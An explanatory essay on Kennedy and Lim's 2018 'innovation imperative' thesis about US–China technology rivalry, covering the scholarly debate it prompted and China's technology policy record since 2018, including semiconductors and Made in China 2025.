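# Kennedy and Lim's "The Innovation Imperative": an explanation of US–China technology rivalry and its record since 2018

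## What the article argues

In international relations, the innovation imperative is a rising middle-income state's need to acquire and develop new technology to keep growing and gaining power. Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim proposed the idea in *The innovation imperative* (2018), an article on the rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that China, the rising state, meets this need in ways that harm the United States, the dominant state, by weakening American security and damaging the international order that the United States prefers.

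Kennedy and Lim both work at the Australian National University. Kennedy studies the politics of science and technology in China, India and the United States, and returned to the subject in *America's Advantages* (2025). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Lim's main interest as economic security, including economic coercion. Their article appeared in May 2018 in *International Affairs*, the journal of the London think tank Chatham House (volume 94, issue 3, pages 553–572). The copy in their university's repository is under embargo until the end of 2099, so this account relies on two open texts. Manoj Joshi's *Invest, Acquire, Dominate* (2019), a paper for the Observer Research Foundation in India, quotes the article's definition and explains its framework. The other text is Lim's 2019 essay for the journal *Global Asia*, which The AsiaN carried as *The US, China and 'Technology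 War'*.

### The setting in 2017 and 2018

The article came out just after both governments had moved technology to the centre of national policy. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan for artificial intelligence. According to Joshi's summary, China was to reach world level in AI by 2020 and make breakthroughs in AI theory by 2025, and AI was to become the driving force of industrial upgrading. Later that year the Trump administration published its first National Security Strategy, with the premise that "economic security is national security". Lim warns in an essay that, on this premise, almost any policy that officials think good for the economy could pass as a security measure.

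In March 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative released its findings on China's practices in technology transfer, intellectual property and innovation. The findings are usually called the Section 301 report, after the part of the 1974 Trade Act under which the office investigated. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) point to the report's 116 mentions of Made in China 2025, rather than to the tariffs on steel and soybeans that drew public attention. Made in China 2025 was China's ten-year plan, released in May 2015, to upgrade its manufacturing in ten priority sectors, including robotics, new-energy vehicles and advanced medical devices.

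Kennedy and Lim's article followed two months later, so they had probably finished most of it before the report appeared. The harshest measures in the dispute came after the article.

### Why a middle-income state has to innovate

The argument starts from what economists call the middle-income trap, in which a country stops growing while its people are still only moderately well off. A poor country can grow for a long time by making simple goods cheaply. But as it grows, wages rise, and the factories that came for cheap labour begin to leave for poorer places. Its own firms cannot yet make the sophisticated products that rich countries sell, so growth may stall. China had reason to worry about this. In 2019 Joshi put its income per head at about a quarter of the average for high-income countries. Its population was also ageing rapidly, and its market reforms were unfinished.

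The way out is to move to the technological frontier, which means making things that cheaper competitors cannot make and eventually inventing some of them. Kennedy and Lim, as quoted by Joshi, say a rising state in this position has to acquire and develop new technologies to "overcome the structural challenges facing middle-income states and continue its international ascent". This definition combines a need for growth with a need for power. A middle-income country with no ambition to rise could settle for slow growth and foreign machines, but China's leaders could not do so and still expect to catch up with the United States.

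Lim later added a domestic reason in the 2019 essay. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party's legitimacy, and with it the country's political stability, rests on a long record of strong economic performance. On that view, stagnation would threaten the government as well as incomes.

There are grounds for reading "imperative" in a weaker sense. The middle-income trap is a theory about how countries develop, and Englert-Yang (2023), in *A Geopolitical Analysis of Innovation for Middle-Income Escape*, likens it to older modernisation theories, which also assumed that development follows one universal logic. China's ambition also predates its middle-income status. Joshi traces the slogan "catch up and surpass" back through the Four Modernisations, a programme that Premier Zhou Enlai set out in 1975 to make China a great power by 2000, and further back to revolutionaries who wanted to end a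 "century of humiliation" at foreign hands. China was a poor country then, with no low-cost export advantage to lose. The middle-income problem therefore cannot fully explain why China wants advanced technology, but it does help explain why that goal became so pressing in the 2010s. That may be enough for Kennedy and Lim's purposes, since leaders who believe they must innovate or stagnate will behave much as if it were true.

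### Making, transacting and taking

"The Innovation Imperative" argues that every rising state has three ways to get new technology. *Making* means supporting domestic producers through subsidies, tax credits and barriers against foreign competition. *Transacting* means buying or licensing technology from a foreign owner. *Taking* means gaining technology without a transaction, whether through open-source information, people who trained abroad, foreign consultants, lax enforcement of intellectual property rights or espionage. Taking can be legal, as when an engineer earns a doctorate in California and goes home to work in Shanghai.

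The routes overlap, as they did with China's high-speed railways. In the 2000s China invited bids for 200 high-speed train sets, and Alstom of France, Siemens of Germany, Bombardier and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki responded. The foreign companies wanted a share of a huge market, and China's state-owned train builders used that wish to obtain their technology, which was transacting. A great deal of making followed. The president of China South Car, one of the builders, said in 2010 that for every yuan the company spent on foreign technology it spent three more on absorbing it, and that 10,000 scientists and technicians in 14 research institutions had worked on its trains. By 2019, in Joshi's judgement, China was a world leader in high-speed rail and had surpassed its former suppliers in developing the technology further.

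Forced technology transfer is harder to classify. A foreign company agrees to share its know-how as a condition of doing business in China, which is formally a transaction, but the deal looks much more like taking if the company feels it had no choice. Lim's essay treats forced transfer and outright theft alike as ways for a government to sidestep ordinary market processes. Many people in Washington used an even broader category. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Should the U.S. Start a Trade War with China over Tech?* (2018) grouped cyber-espionage, forced sharing, state-backed purchases of Western companies and the return of researchers to China as an asymmetric shortcut to the technological frontier. Buying a company and moving home are ordinarily legal, but that difference can seem unimportant to someone watching China catch up.

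### Two kinds of externality

An externality is an effect that an activity has on people who take no part in it. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The owner and the customers agree on a price without counting this harm. Externalities can also be good. Ding and Dafoe, who cite Kennedy and Lim as similar earlier work, give the example of research into foundational technologies, where private companies invest too little because much of the benefit goes to others.

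Kennedy and Lim apply the idea to relations between states. China pursues technology for its own growth and standing, and this does some harm to the United States. A *negative security externality* is significant harm to the dominant state's security, and a *negative order externality* is harm to the dominant state's preferred international order.

The security harm comes mostly from dual use. A technology that a company sells for civilian purposes may also have a military use, and the seller's country may one day face it on a battlefield. Governments worried about this throughout the Cold War. Lim saw a new difficulty in the growing range of technologies that might count as dual-use, in fields such as AI, biotechnology and robotics, where not all the applications are known yet. Security officials dislike risk, so they may restrict a technology because of a danger that is still speculative.

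This order is the set of rules and expectations under which companies compete across borders without governments unfairly favoring any of them, and inventors keep their rights. Joshi lists the American complaints that Chinese industrial policy unfairly disadvantages Western companies, forces them to share technology and sometimes involves theft. He thinks much of this breaks World Trade Organization rules and some of it is clearly illegal.

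The two harms are distinct, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If China obeyed every trade rule and bought a foreign chip company at a fair price in an open auction, the American order would be intact, but the purchase might still strengthen the Chinese army. If China instead subsidized solar panels until every foreign maker closed, it would badly damage the rules of open competition without raising a military concern.

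### An illustration: semiconductors before 2018

China used all three routes in trying to build a chip industry before 2018. This example is not Kennedy and Lim's own; the facts come from Joshi, and the pairing of each route with an externality is an inference from the definitions. Chips are a good example because much depends on them and few companies can make the best ones. Ding and Dafoe class integrated circuits, from 1980 to the present, among the assets that matter because an adversary could cut off the supply and the buyer would find few substitutes. By the mid-2010s China had Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, but all of them still needed chips from the United States and elsewhere.

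Making began in earnest in 2014, when China announced a national investment fund for integrated circuits to promote the design, production, packaging and testing of chips at home. Joshi gives its size as $150 billion but doesn't separate money in hand from money the government hoped to raise. The plainest externality is to order, because when a state backs its own companies with sums of that kind, foreign rivals no longer compete only with other companies. There is also a slower effect on security. If the fund succeeds, the United States loses the power to deny China chips, and the Chinese armed forces gain a supplier that no foreign government can cut off.

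The attempt at transacting came a year later, in 2015, when Tsinghua Unigroup offered $23 billion for Micron Technology, a large American maker of memory chips. Unigroup made computer hardware and software. A holding company of Tsinghua University owned 51 per cent of it, and an asset-management firm under the businessman Zhao Weiguo owned the rest. According to Joshi, the offer was turned down by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government body that reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. Such a review can also end a deal without a formal refusal, since a company that expects one has good reason to decline the offer. The main externality was to security, because Micron's designs, factories and engineers would have passed to a company controlled by a Chinese public university. There was also an order externality, because some of the buyer's money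 came from the state, whose chip fund had put about $1.6 billion into Unigroup. Yet the American chipmaker Intel had also considered Unigroup worth investing in, and held a 20 per cent stake worth $1.5 billion.

Joshi's evidence on taking concerns espionage in general more than chips. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen missile technology and design information for American thermonuclear weapons. The committee's closest finding to semiconductors was that China had been able to buy high-performance computers, which could help in designing and testing nuclear weapons, after Cold War controls loosened. From 2010 the security company Mandiant published reports on break-ins at companies, defence contractors and other institutions. The harm from stealing weapons designs is almost purely a security externality, while stealing commercial secrets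 mainly damages order, because inventors and investors rely on the rule that the thief has broken.

The Micron episode also shows why blocking a purchase settles so little. China needed memory chips just as much after the deal failed, and with buying ruled out, its remaining options were making and taking. The United States objects to making on the grounds that it breaks the rules of open competition, and objects even more strongly to taking. By closing the least offensive route for security reasons, it gave China a reason to rely more on the two that do more harm to the international order.

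### Why the dominant state reacts

The United States has the most to lose on both counts. It leads militarily, so any spread of advanced technology to a large rival shrinks its lead, and the existing rules are largely the ones it wants. Externalities are by-products, so a Chinese official who thinks only about wages in Guangdong can cause them without intending harm. The argument doesn't require the United States to be paranoid, either. Its main attraction is that the two governments can collide without either one misjudging the other.

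Lim concluded in the 2019 essay that technology competition is an enduring feature of world politics, and that "technology war" is a poor name for it because wars end. Trade wars usually begin when a struggling industry presses its government for protection, and they end when the harm has spread widely enough for politicians to want a compromise. Technology competition draws on concern for national security, which extends far beyond any one industry.

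Unlike an exporter, an importer of technology fears being cut off from it. In 2018 the Trump administration temporarily barred American companies from selling components to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, because it had breached a settlement in a sanctions case. ZTE nearly went out of business, and as many as 75,000 people could have lost their jobs. China's president, Xi Jinping, has compared reliance on imported core technology to "building our house on top of someone else's walls". American restrictions therefore increase China's need for its own technology, the same need that drove the behaviour the Americans objected to. Other scholars call this spiral a technology security dilemma.

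Besides imposing restrictions, a worried dominant state can try to innovate faster by spending more on its own research and education. The two responses may conflict, and Ding and Dafoe note that in many cases export restrictions hold back innovation in the country that imposes them.

Kennedy and Lim's historical case, the technology rivalry between the United States and Japan in the late 1980s, is a useful check on their argument. Japan was not a middle-income country, and Joshi writes that it had already closed its technology gap with the West by 1978, yet the Americans were still alarmed. A dominant state can evidently feel harmed by a competitor that is under no innovation imperative. The imperative makes a rivalry more persistent, because a state that fears stagnation has a lot to lose by giving way. On a strict reading of Kennedy and Lim's definition, the imperative will end once China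 becomes a high-income country, though the externalities may continue.

Chatham House, which owns the journal, raised a different objection in the same month. In *Arguments Over Innovation Capacity Miss How Much the US and China Are Intertwined* (2018), it criticised the habit of comparing American with Chinese technological strength. It argued that innovation had gone global along with manufacturing, and that the two countries were not separate economies competing for supremacy. Intel's stake in Unigroup fits this view well. Lim accepted the interdependence but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote in the essay that deep ties leave each side open to manoeuvres by the other, so the rivalry could go on for a long time, move against counter-move. ZTE's experience favours Lim on this point, since an American order could bring the company so close to ruin only because it bought its parts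 from America.

### Artificial intelligence and Lim's expectations

The argument does not depend on AI. Lim's essay mentions it twice, once in a list of topics in the news, next to Huawei's 5G equipment and cyber-espionage, and once as an example of a field whose military uses are hard to foresee. The mechanism applies to any technology that a rising state needs and that has military value or attracts heavy state support. Chips illustrate the whole mechanism, and railways only part of it. AI would be a strong case, given China's 2017 plan.

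Lim made the clearest statements about the future in 2019, writing alone a year after the article. He expected American and Chinese policy to grow more alike, because fear for national security was pushing the United States towards the activist industrial policy that China already had. He suggested that the competition's most important effect might be how it changed the two political systems, more than who won the race for a particular technology.

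Lim was more guarded about decoupling, the deliberate unwinding of ties between the two economies. He wrote that if each country excluded the other from producing sensitive technologies, parallel networks of trade and investment would form, students and researchers would stop moving between the two countries, and smaller countries would be pressed to choose a side. The Trump administration was already pressing European governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. He thought a little separation might help by making both sides feel less exposed, and restrained competition could produce useful inventions, as the space race had. Too much separation would be gravely risky because it would silence the people in each country who had a stake in good relations. Lim also thought that the trade war might be nearing its end, and that a final agreement could address some US concerns while persuading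 Chinese leaders that nobody was trying to contain China.

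## How other scholars have used and challenged the argument

Joshi comes closest to adopting Kennedy and Lim's whole argument, though he applies it more than he tests it. He uses their definition of the imperative, their three routes to technology and both externalities. He judges that the externalities fit the facts because the United States sees China as a threat to both its security and its preferred world order.

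Other scholars have cited the article for narrower points. Ding and Dafoe cite it in two footnotes, once among works that connect economics with national security and once among studies of technology's place in grand strategy. Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025), in *Driven to Self-Reliance*, cite it when they observe that China has turned in recent years to developing technology on its own. In Kennedy and Lim's broader framework, a rising state can also meet its need for technology by buying it abroad.

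The harder challenges come from scholars who explain the same rivalry differently, including Kennedy and Lim themselves in later, separate work.

### Which technologies are strategic

Ding and Dafoe offer a test for which technologies a government should worry about when it fears a rival's technology. Like Kennedy and Lim, they rely on externalities, but Kennedy and Lim mean harms that one state does to another, while Ding and Dafoe begin inside a single country, with a company or a branch of the armed forces that ignores how its choices affect the rest of the nation. For instance, a manufacturer may buy a vital part from the cheapest foreign supplier without counting what the whole economy would lose if that supplier stopped selling.

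They express the test as a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is an asset's economic or military usefulness. *Externality* is the extent to which companies and individual military organisations, left to themselves, would handle the asset badly from the nation's point of view. *Nationalization* is the extent to which the benefit or harm falls on one nation and not on its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here.

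Since the factors multiply, an asset that scores close to zero on any one of them isn't strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so it scores low on externality. The ITER fusion project is important and far too big for any single company, but 35 nations take part and the gains will spread among them. Aircraft engines score well on all three factors.

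The externality can take several forms. Some assets are *cumulative*, so an early lead is hard to overcome, as with aircraft engines. Others work like *infrastructure* and benefit many industries besides the one that built them, as American railways did between 1850 and 1890. *Dependency* arises when suppliers are few and substitutes are scarce. At the time of the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives, and the British blockade cut Germany off from them.

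Ding and Dafoe tried the test on American policy towards Japan. In 1986 Washington negotiated limits on imports of machine tools, mainly to protect the industries that supplied its armed forces. The limits covered every kind of machine tool, though the country really depended on Japan for only a few, such as grinders for ceramics. They also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were reducing that dependence. Defence planners had also overlooked Avtex, an American company that was the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets. Avtex announced in November 1988 that it was closing. Ding and Dafoe admit that such cases cannot prove that a better list would have made the country stronger, but the cases suggest that an alarmed dominant state may restrict the wrong things, so its reaction is a poor measure of the harm it has suffered.

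In AI, Ding and Dafoe find all three forms and consider infrastructure the most central, because AI can improve so many other industries. They think dependency gets disproportionate attention, especially dependency on chips and the machines that make them. The forms can also conflict. American companies held about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, which gave Washington a means of pressure on China. But equipment makers benefit from scale, so sales lost in China could strengthen European and Japanese competitors at American expense. Kennedy and Lim's two externalities don't cover this harm, because both are harms that the rising state causes, while this one would result from the dominant state's response.

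### Harm on one side or fear on both

In Kennedy and Lim's account, the rising state harms the dominant one. Lim soon gave China's fears equal weight. In *Conscious Decoupling*, a chapter on the events of 2019, Lim and Ferguson argue that the two countries have fallen into a *technology security dilemma*.

Lim and Ferguson extend the idea of a security dilemma from arms races to technology. A security dilemma begins when one side's effort to protect itself makes another feel less safe. If someone buys a gun for self-defence, a neighbour who is unsure why may buy one too, and the first owner then has more to fear than before. States are especially prone to this because no world government protects them. Lim and Ferguson apply the idea to technology because the American and Chinese governments now define security so broadly. The Chinese Communist Party treats anything that weakens its authority,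 such as a stalled economy, as a matter of security. Lim and Ferguson keep the innovation imperative as the reason American restrictions alarm Beijing so much.

Their main example is semiconductors. China was importing about 90 per cent of the advanced chips it needed, and American officials saw its efforts to end this dependence as threats to national security. They blocked acquisitions and indicted Chinese companies and individuals. In April 2018 they imposed the ban on ZTE, which Trump lifted that July. In May 2019 the administration put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and it later announced that it was adding 28 more Chinese organisations, including companies that worked on AI and voice recognition. Washington scaled back or delayed some of these measures, but the Chinese government still pushed harder for self-sufficiency, which renewed the original American worry.

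A second spiral involved Huawei's ties to the state. Huawei is privately owned, but state support helped it become a world leader in 5G equipment. The United States and allies such as Australia feared that Beijing could use the influence it gained from this support to make Huawei spy through the networks it built, so they were reluctant to let the company run their own networks. China responded by giving its leading technology companies more help and expanding the state's role in the economy. This brought those companies closer to the state, which increased the original fear.

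If fear is the cause, reassurance should help. Lim and Ferguson suggest that the United States could promise not to interfere with the markets that supply Chinese companies. To make the promise believable, it could accept an enforcement system like the World Trade Organization's and invite the European Union and Japan to watch for violations. Failing that, Congress could define in law when the government may intervene in markets on security grounds. China could reduce the state's control over its technology companies. Huawei might list its shares on an American exchange, which would subject it to strict reporting rules, or license its 5G technology to foreign companies, an idea its founder, Ren Zhengfei, had suggested.

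Lim and Ferguson's most ambitious proposal is a treaty modelled on the arms limitation agreements of the 1970s. Each country would limit the other's access to a few sensitive industries and leave trade in the rest alone. They call this "conscious decoupling". They concede that these ideas may all be unrealistic, but add that decoupling might eventually calm both sides by itself. If China had its own supply chains, it would no longer need to fear American export controls.

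Separation would relieve only some of the fear, however. Chinese companies could not spy through networks they had no part in, but China would still be a large military rival, perhaps a stronger one for having its own chip industry, so the security externality would remain. Reassurance would also have a limited effect. An American promise to keep selling chips would remove one reason for self-reliance, but China, as a middle-income country, would still want to move into more valuable products. The dilemma explains the timing better than one-sided harm does, because Chinese policy hardened just after the American measures.

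Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024), in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, approach the same fear from the Western side. They use the political scientist Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, in which states align against the country that looks most threatening, even if it isn't the most powerful. Walt judged a threat by total power, geographical closeness, offensive capability and aggressive intentions. Papageorgiou and colleagues set closeness aside for emerging technologies, since a cyberattack can come from anywhere. They assess China's power by its progress in AI, quantum computing and big data, its offensive capability by military–civil fusion (the sharing of technology between civilian companies and the armed forces), and its intentions by covert operations such as hacking and disinformation. They examine bans on Chinese companies, export restrictions and new alignments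 among Western states between 2017 and 2023, and describe the pattern as "gradual balancing".

This account better explains the behavior of US allies. Australia had no global leadership to defend, but it had its own reasons to keep Huawei out of its 5G network. If a Chinese hacker steals a company's designs, Kennedy and Lim would treat the theft as a way to get technology, while Papageorgiou and colleagues treat it as a sign of hostile intent. In Walt's theory, states form coalitions against those they perceive as threatening, so a rising state that only wants to grow can still provoke one.

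But intentions are hard to measure. Papageorgiou and colleagues call them the least theorised part of Walt's scheme and present their own study as a plausibility probe, a preliminary check before a proper test. Japan is also an awkward case for them, because Washington restricted Japanese machine tools in the name of national security in the 1980s even though Japan was an American ally.

### Invention or diffusion

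Jeffrey Ding, who wrote *The Logic of Strategic Assets* with Dafoe, has since argued that both governments worry too much about who invents things. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he argues that a major innovation's effect on the balance of power depends mostly on which countries adopt and spread it, not on which introduced it first. He makes the full case in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Drezner, Wei and colleagues summarise and dispute it in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025).

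Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. He uses history to argue that a country rises by spreading these technologies through its economy, whereas many scholars had believed that it rises by dominating a few new industries early and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century, the United States spread basic chemical processes and machine tools through many industries and overtook Britain, although Germany had the star scientists in chemistry. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which then had the productivity boom of the 1990s. Ding attributes such outcomes largely to skills. Besides a few brilliant inventors, a country needs a great many engineers who can make a technology work in ordinary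 businesses. He judged the United States better placed than China to develop those skills for AI.

If Ding is right, the innovation imperative is partly misnamed, because a middle-income country can grow for years by bringing its ordinary factories and hospitals up to the standard of its best ones. Doing so takes little invention and gives other countries little reason to object. A Chinese breakthrough would also matter less to the economic balance than Washington tends to assume. But Ding's theory does much less to weaken the argument about the security externality, because an air force can use a better engine even if the rest of the economy never benefits from it.

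The reviewers' main complaint is that Ding's argument depends on hindsight. Drezner writes that Ding offers no way to recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, and that the payoff comes so late that few politicians would plan for it. He also finds the book "devoid of politics" because Ding says little about who wins and loses when a technology spreads. David Kang disputes the Japanese case, arguing that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, whereas China is. If Kang is right, Japan's failure supports Ding's diffusion argument less than Ding supposes. Wei and Solingen wonder whether AI might break the historical pattern by replacing workers and so driving its own spread. They also think Ding neglects the international system, since a country's success in spreading a technology may depend on foreign platforms, technical standards and supply chains.

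Summers and Kwok (2018) focus entirely on this international side in *Arguments Over Innovation Capacity*, the Chatham House comment on how intertwined the two countries are. They argue that innovation works best when innovators have connections across borders, and that China had joined these networks through its strengths. Its manufacturers improved production methods, and its huge consumer market suited companies that wanted to try new products. Foreign multinationals also did a significant part of the research and development in China. Summers and Kwok conclude that fully indigenous innovation was impossible and that Western countries should work with China as a partner.

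The C919 airliner, a showpiece of Xi's industrial policy, illustrates their point. Joshi wrote in 2019 that only half of its components would be Chinese, and that its engines came from CFM, a joint venture of an American and a French company. An American who counts the C919 as a gain for China should also count the engine sales as a gain for the United States. Kennedy and Lim's framework focuses on the harm to the dominant state, which makes such shared gains easy to overlook. But the gains last only while both governments allow the exchange, and Summers and Kwok already saw signs that Chinese policy was turning back towards self-reliance.

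### Compulsion or choice

Tan and colleagues study why China's policy changed, and they challenge the idea that a state's position in the world dictates its policy. For about three decades China combined its own technological ambitions with deep involvement in foreign research and production. Theories in which rising states always distrust dependence, or always welcome openness, cannot explain both this period and what followed. Tan and colleagues propose that the change was caused by *knowledge shocks*, unexpected events that reveal something new about the risks or rewards of relying on others. Chinese ministries had long disagreed about foreign technology, with the military more suspicious and the commerce ministry keener on openness, and a shock gave the leadership a way to unite them.

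Tan and colleagues identify two events. The first came in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how American technology companies helped their government to spy abroad. The second was the ZTE ban of April 2018. To trace the effects, Tan and colleagues measured how often certain terms appeared in 482,220 articles from Chinese newspapers, published between 2005 and 2021 with "technology", "innovation" or "science and technology" in the title. Terms such as "network security" became much more common after Snowden's revelations. "Chokepoint", "self-reliance" and similar words began to appear more often in the month of the ZTE ban and spread well beyond the security press. Use of "international cooperation" levelled off and declined.

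Official newspapers print what the party wants people to read, so Tan and colleagues also looked for changes in policy. In early 2014 the leadership set up a high-level group on network security, chaired by Xi, and a network security law followed in 2016. After 2018, party and government documents referred far more often to chokepoints. Xi's leadership alone doesn't seem to explain these changes. He took power in late 2012, and in March 2013 he was still calling for more exchanges with foreign technology. He began to speak of network security that August, after Snowden's disclosures.

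The timing is persuasive, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Tan and colleagues draw. China announced its chip fund in 2014 and Made in China 2025 a year later, well before the ZTE ban. A long-standing need can also help cause a sudden change. Tan and colleagues mention that Snowden shocked Europe too, where the main results were new privacy laws and talk of data sovereignty. The same news led to different policies in places with different relations to the United States, which suggests that structure still mattered. Most likely, the imperative explains why China wanted advanced technology throughout the period, and the shocks explain why it came to rely less on buying it and more on making it.

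Kennedy has moved further from structural explanation than Lim. In *Rebellious Follower*, Kennedy (2026) explains Chinese policy since 1949 by "policy paradigms", his term for officials' basic beliefs about how science and technology advance. Two such paradigms have been influential worldwide over the past century. He argues that China followed foreign ideas but rebelled against parts of them. The Crawford School of Public Policy, in *New book explores China's search for technology leadership*, stresses that China copied neither the Soviet Union nor the West.

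An earlier article, Kennedy's *The process of paradigm change* (2024), traces one example, the "innovation systems" approach, which treats innovation as the product of links among companies, universities and government. The approach spread internationally after the 1980s. Kennedy argues that each country reshapes it to fit local beliefs about how far the state should intervene in the economy, and he calls the Chinese version "guided innovation".

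Beliefs can explain why states pursue technology in different ways, which need alone cannot. Joshi recounts that other developing countries also wanted advanced technology but went about getting it differently. India licensed it from abroad and ran programmes to absorb it that never fully succeeded. South Korea borrowed abroad to build selected industries, chose their owners, and later put its research effort into private companies. The choice of approach affects the rivalry because Kennedy and Lim's order externality depends heavily on how a state pursues technology. If China had believed less in state guidance, it might have needed foreign technology just as much but caused fewer complaints about subsidies, though its growing strength would still have worried American generals.

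### What each view leads one to expect

If Chinese policy can change while China's economic position stays much the same, the drive for technology is a choice rather than a compulsion. Kennedy and Lim's argument implies that the drive will last until China has escaped the middle-income problem. If shocks or beliefs matter more than economic position, a new experience or a new generation of officials could lead China back to buying technology from abroad well before then.

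The disagreement over invention and diffusion is about which Chinese successes should worry the United States. Ding's argument implies that a breakthrough confined to a few leading companies will do little to close the economic gap. Kennedy and Lim would still expect Washington to react if the breakthrough had a military use.

The distinction between one-sided harm and mutual fear matters most for policy. If China's rise does real harm to the United States, that harm will continue even if Washington trusts Beijing completely. Lim and Ferguson's diagnosis of mutual fear, like the balance-of-threat account, implies that credible reassurance would calm the rivalry, though they doubted that relations were good enough for either side to offer it.

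## How China's technology drive has gone since 2018

If Kennedy and Lim are right, China should have kept pursuing advanced technology after 2018 even as its efforts worsened relations with the United States, and it should have made more of its own technology wherever foreign governments stopped it from buying. Both expectations are inferences from their framework.

In 2018 the United States put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, explicitly targeting the industries in Made in China 2025. To reduce friction, Chinese officials began to play down the plan's name, which soon disappeared from public discussion. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that the policy continued under other labels and with more money. Tax benefits for innovation, for example, grew by an average of 28.8 per cent a year between 2018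 and 2022.

### Research spending and the new five-year plan

In 2024, by one measure, China overtook the United States in spending on research and development. Hourihan's *It's Official* gives totals of $1.03 trillion for China and $1.01 trillion for the United States, using figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The ranking depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. Economists usually adjust for purchasing power, or what money can buy in each country. According to the OECD (2026), China spent 102 per cent of the American total if 3.5 yuan buy as much research as a dollar does, and 90 to 95 per cent if it takes 4 yuan. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States, up from 8 per cent in 2004.

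Chinese R&D spending rose by another 8.2 per cent in 2025, to 3.93 trillion yuan or 2.8 per cent of GDP, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). Companies accounted for 77.4 per cent of it. Basic research made up only about 7 per cent but grew fastest, by 13.3 per cent. The government wants total spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year until 2030, according to Jin's *China Aims to Boost R&D Spending by Over 7% Per Year* (2026).

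That goal belongs to the current five-year plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026. It is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The leadership promises "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) lists aircraft, gas turbines, software and semiconductors among the fields in which China still depends on the United States, Europe and Japan. In September the authorities added a plan for electronics manufacturing. Its first priority is breakthroughs at every stage of chip production, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). One would expect this priority from a rising state that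 can no longer buy the best chips.

Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) describes the plan as part of Xi's effort to escape the middle-income trap, offset China's demographic decline and protect the country from American export controls. Kennedy and Lim stress the motive of escaping the trap, while the wish for protection from export controls is a reaction to American policy. The plan also aims to raise China's GDP per head to that of a mid-level developed country by 2035.

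### What Made in China 2025 achieved

In 2015, an official advisory body published more than 250 targets for Made in China 2025. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, judged in *Made in China 2025* (2025) that China had broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors. It credits China with success in electric vehicles, power equipment, medicine, ships and space equipment. The table gives some of its findings on Chinese producers' share of their home market.

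| Product | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electric and other new-energy vehicles | 80% | about 91% in 2024 |
| Industrial robots | 70% by 2025 | 52% |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% by 2025 | about 33% |
| Chips | 50% by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 50% by 2020 | 16% in late 2024 |
| Large airliners | 10% by 2025 | 7% in 2024 |

China made large gains even in several areas where it missed its targets. Chinese companies' share of the home market for robots nearly tripled from 18 per cent in 2015. In older types of chip, which go into cars and household appliances, China's share of world production capacity rose from 19 to 33 per cent between 2015 and 2023. The chip targets were unrealistic from the start, but China is still failing in the most advanced chips after more than $150 billion of state-led investment in the industry. Scott Kennedy (2026), in *The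 Power of Innovation*, reports that between 20 and 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, compared with 90 per cent at its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

China has done much better with cars than with aircraft. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (not to be confused with Andrew Kennedy) explains that carmakers worldwide make tens of millions of vehicles a year, and a company can improve its product a little with every batch. BYD, the largest Chinese maker of electric cars, sold about 69,000 new-energy vehicles in 2015 and almost 4.3 million in 2024. Airliners sell in the low thousands, and one serious accident could ruin a new manufacturer's chances. COMAC, the state-owned company that makes the C919, delivered 13 of them in 2024. Joshi had expected half of the C919's components to be Chinese, but a 2025 analysis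 cited by Scott Kennedy found that 90 per cent came from foreign suppliers.

He also asks separately whether Chinese companies succeed and whether they disrupt the rest of their industry, two questions that Kennedy and Lim tend to treat as one. In electric cars they did both, because subsidised companies built far more than China could absorb and exported the surplus at low prices. In airliners they have done neither. In advanced chips they have failed but still disrupted the industry, as China and the United States both spent heavily on it and imposed restrictions. Medicines are awkward for Kennedy and Lim because Chinese companies have succeeded there without much disruption. The number of new chemical drugs that China approved for clinical trials rose from 493 in 2019 to 1,247 in 2024, and Western drug companies mostly regard the Chinese ones as useful partners. A rising state can evidently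 reach the frontier in some fields without doing much harm to the order that the dominant state prefers.

### Buying technology

China still buys a lot of foreign technology. According to Scott Kennedy's figures, it paid $45.8 billion to license foreign intellectual property in 2024 and received $10.1 billion for its own. In 2015 it had received only $1.1 billion.

Chinese takeovers of foreign technology companies became harder around 2018, when the United States tightened its screening of foreign investment to prevent China from acquiring critical technology this way. In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea had bought Kuka, a German company that is among the world's four leading makers of industrial robots. That purchase alone met China's target of having a robot company in the global top five. It also created a clear security externality, since Kuka's robotic arms now help automate Chinese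 military production lines.

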